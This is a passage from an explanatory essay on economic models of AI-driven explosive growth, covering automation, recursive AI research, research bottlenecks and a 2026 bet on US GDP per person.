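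These expectations have a basis in growth theory. Normally, a country that doubles its machines without adding workers gets much less than double the output. If capital earns 40% of income, output rises by about 32%, and each further doubling costs twice as much to maintain. Growth from investment alone therefore fades. If AI and robots could do all the work, machines would be the workers too, and doubling them would double output. Growth would then be:

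growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

With the values that Jones and Tonetti use, growth after machines replace workers would be 20% (the share of output invested) × 0.4 (output per unit of capital) − 5% (depreciation) = 3% a year. So replacing workers doesn't by itself make growth explode. To reach 15%, the economy would have to invest half its output or get two and a half times as much from each unit of capital.

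*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods, using the US government's tables of what each industry buys from the others. If production concentrated on the industries that make more machines, the economy could double in about a year. That is a maximum speed for an economy in which the bottlenecks are already gone.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue more broadly that AI could greatly speed up growth. An AI workforce can grow as fast as people can build computers for it, whereas the human population now grows slowly. More workers also produce more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once, so doubling both workers and machines can more than double output. A rapid burst of automation would add a further jump. They examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively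 rules out growth ten times as fast as today's. Trammell and Korinek's review of the theory similarly found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not.

Partial automation may also raise growth a lot. In the model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated 50% to 70%. This is consistent with the worked example, where automating tasks worth 30% of spending at most doubles output, if automation is fast enough and investors build the equipment in time. Doubling output in four years requires growth of almost 20% a year.

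Weak links also limit output much less near full automation. Suppose that tasks worth 95% of spending became free and people moved to the remaining 5%. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would be 72 times as large. Jones and Tonetti get about 3.6 times by assuming that nobody moves, but that assumption is hard to defend if 95% of tasks no longer need anyone. Either way, if people must always do the last 5%, growth eventually drops to the slow rate at which people improve.

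Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls the explosive results a "trivial consequence" of removing labour from the equation. Output then depends only on things people can accumulate, and small changes in the assumed returns decide whether it levels off or accelerates towards infinity. The objection is fair but limited, because it shows only that we can't learn from these models whether AI will be able to do all the work, which is what the two sides disagree about. Today's agents are far from able to do that, even in offices.

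### Can research speed itself up?

In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, faster research adds almost nothing by 2030, because research spending rises only in line with GDP. A 5% increase in GDP would lift TFP growth from 1.00% to at most 1.05% a year. Even if research spending stayed at the extreme scenario's level forever, the stock of ideas would end up only about 10% larger, and that would take decades.

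This is likely a lower bound because the model takes AI progress as given, so it leaves out the feedback in which research improves the agents and better agents speed up further research.

Korinek also co-wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which includes these loops and reaches very different results. In the first loop, progress in one field of research, such as software, helps others, such as chip design. In the second, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity, meaning infinite output in the model, within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change that, as long as automation advanced fast enough.

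If AI did all the research on AI software and the supply of computing stayed the same, progress could speed up or slow down depending on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Better software lets the same computers do more research, so each doubling contributes to the next. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 18% less time than the one before, and if the first takes a year, infinitely many would fit into about five and a half years. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Korinek and colleagues use a long-run value of about 0.35 for the whole economy, which would make each doubling take more than three times as long as the last. That figure probably understates r for software, where researchers can test an idea in hours, but nobody knows by how much.

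*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which AI can help with research on AI. More efficient AI does more of the work it can already do with the same amount of computing, which is like adding researchers. More capable AI can do a larger share of the research. Bottlenecks limit the gains from efficiency alone, because a thousand extra programmers don't help much if a person still has to choose every experiment. Better capability can remove such bottlenecks.

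The evidence from late 2026 supports both sides. AI companies report that AI has sped up their own research, and agents now write nearly all of Anthropic's code. But agents are much better at running experiments than at choosing which ones are worth running. In tests by METR and Epoch AI, they finished week-long software tasks but designed evaluations that were no use to researchers and misread a failed experiment.

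The bottleneck formula gives some idea of what partial automation would do. On GitHub, the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort was 0.25. If AI research is similar, and agents did half the work for free while researchers moved to the rest, research would go 2.5 times as fast. If agents did nine-tenths, it would go about 22 times as fast. The last few tasks matter far more than the first half, so a company that says agents do most of its work may still be a long way from a self-sustaining loop. The calculation leaves out computing power. Experiments on large models need a lot of it, and agents that design more experiments have to share the same chips.

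Outside AI labs, faster research may not mean more important research. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model firms that choose between combining similar ideas, which is safe, and combining distant ones, which is riskier but pays more. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors replace each invention sooner, which reduces the reward for a risky bet. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms in the model turn to small improvements. Knowledge growth can still speed up, because the small improvements come more often, or it can slow down. In one study they cite, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics shrank by almost 5%.

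Much of the argument is still untested. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to future work. It also leaves out research taste, the ability to pick worthwhile questions, which may be the most important weak link.

### The bet

In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho backed his view with a bet of $240,000 against $60,000 from three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Ho lose if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Using the peak instead of the previous year's level means that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. In November EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gave Moll's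 own stake as $80,000 against $20,000, double the figure in the August terms.

At odds of four to one, Moll's side comes out ahead on average if the chance of such a year is below 20%. The other side may think the chance is well above 20%, because winning $40,000 means less to someone who expects everybody to be several times richer by then.

The bet's 15% threshold is also very high. MacAskill would lose the bet even if growth reached 12% a year, which would prove Amodei right. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15.4% in the final year, or about 15.0% per person if the population grows as fast as the scenario's labour force. Even that would be too close to the threshold to settle the bet without the official revisions.
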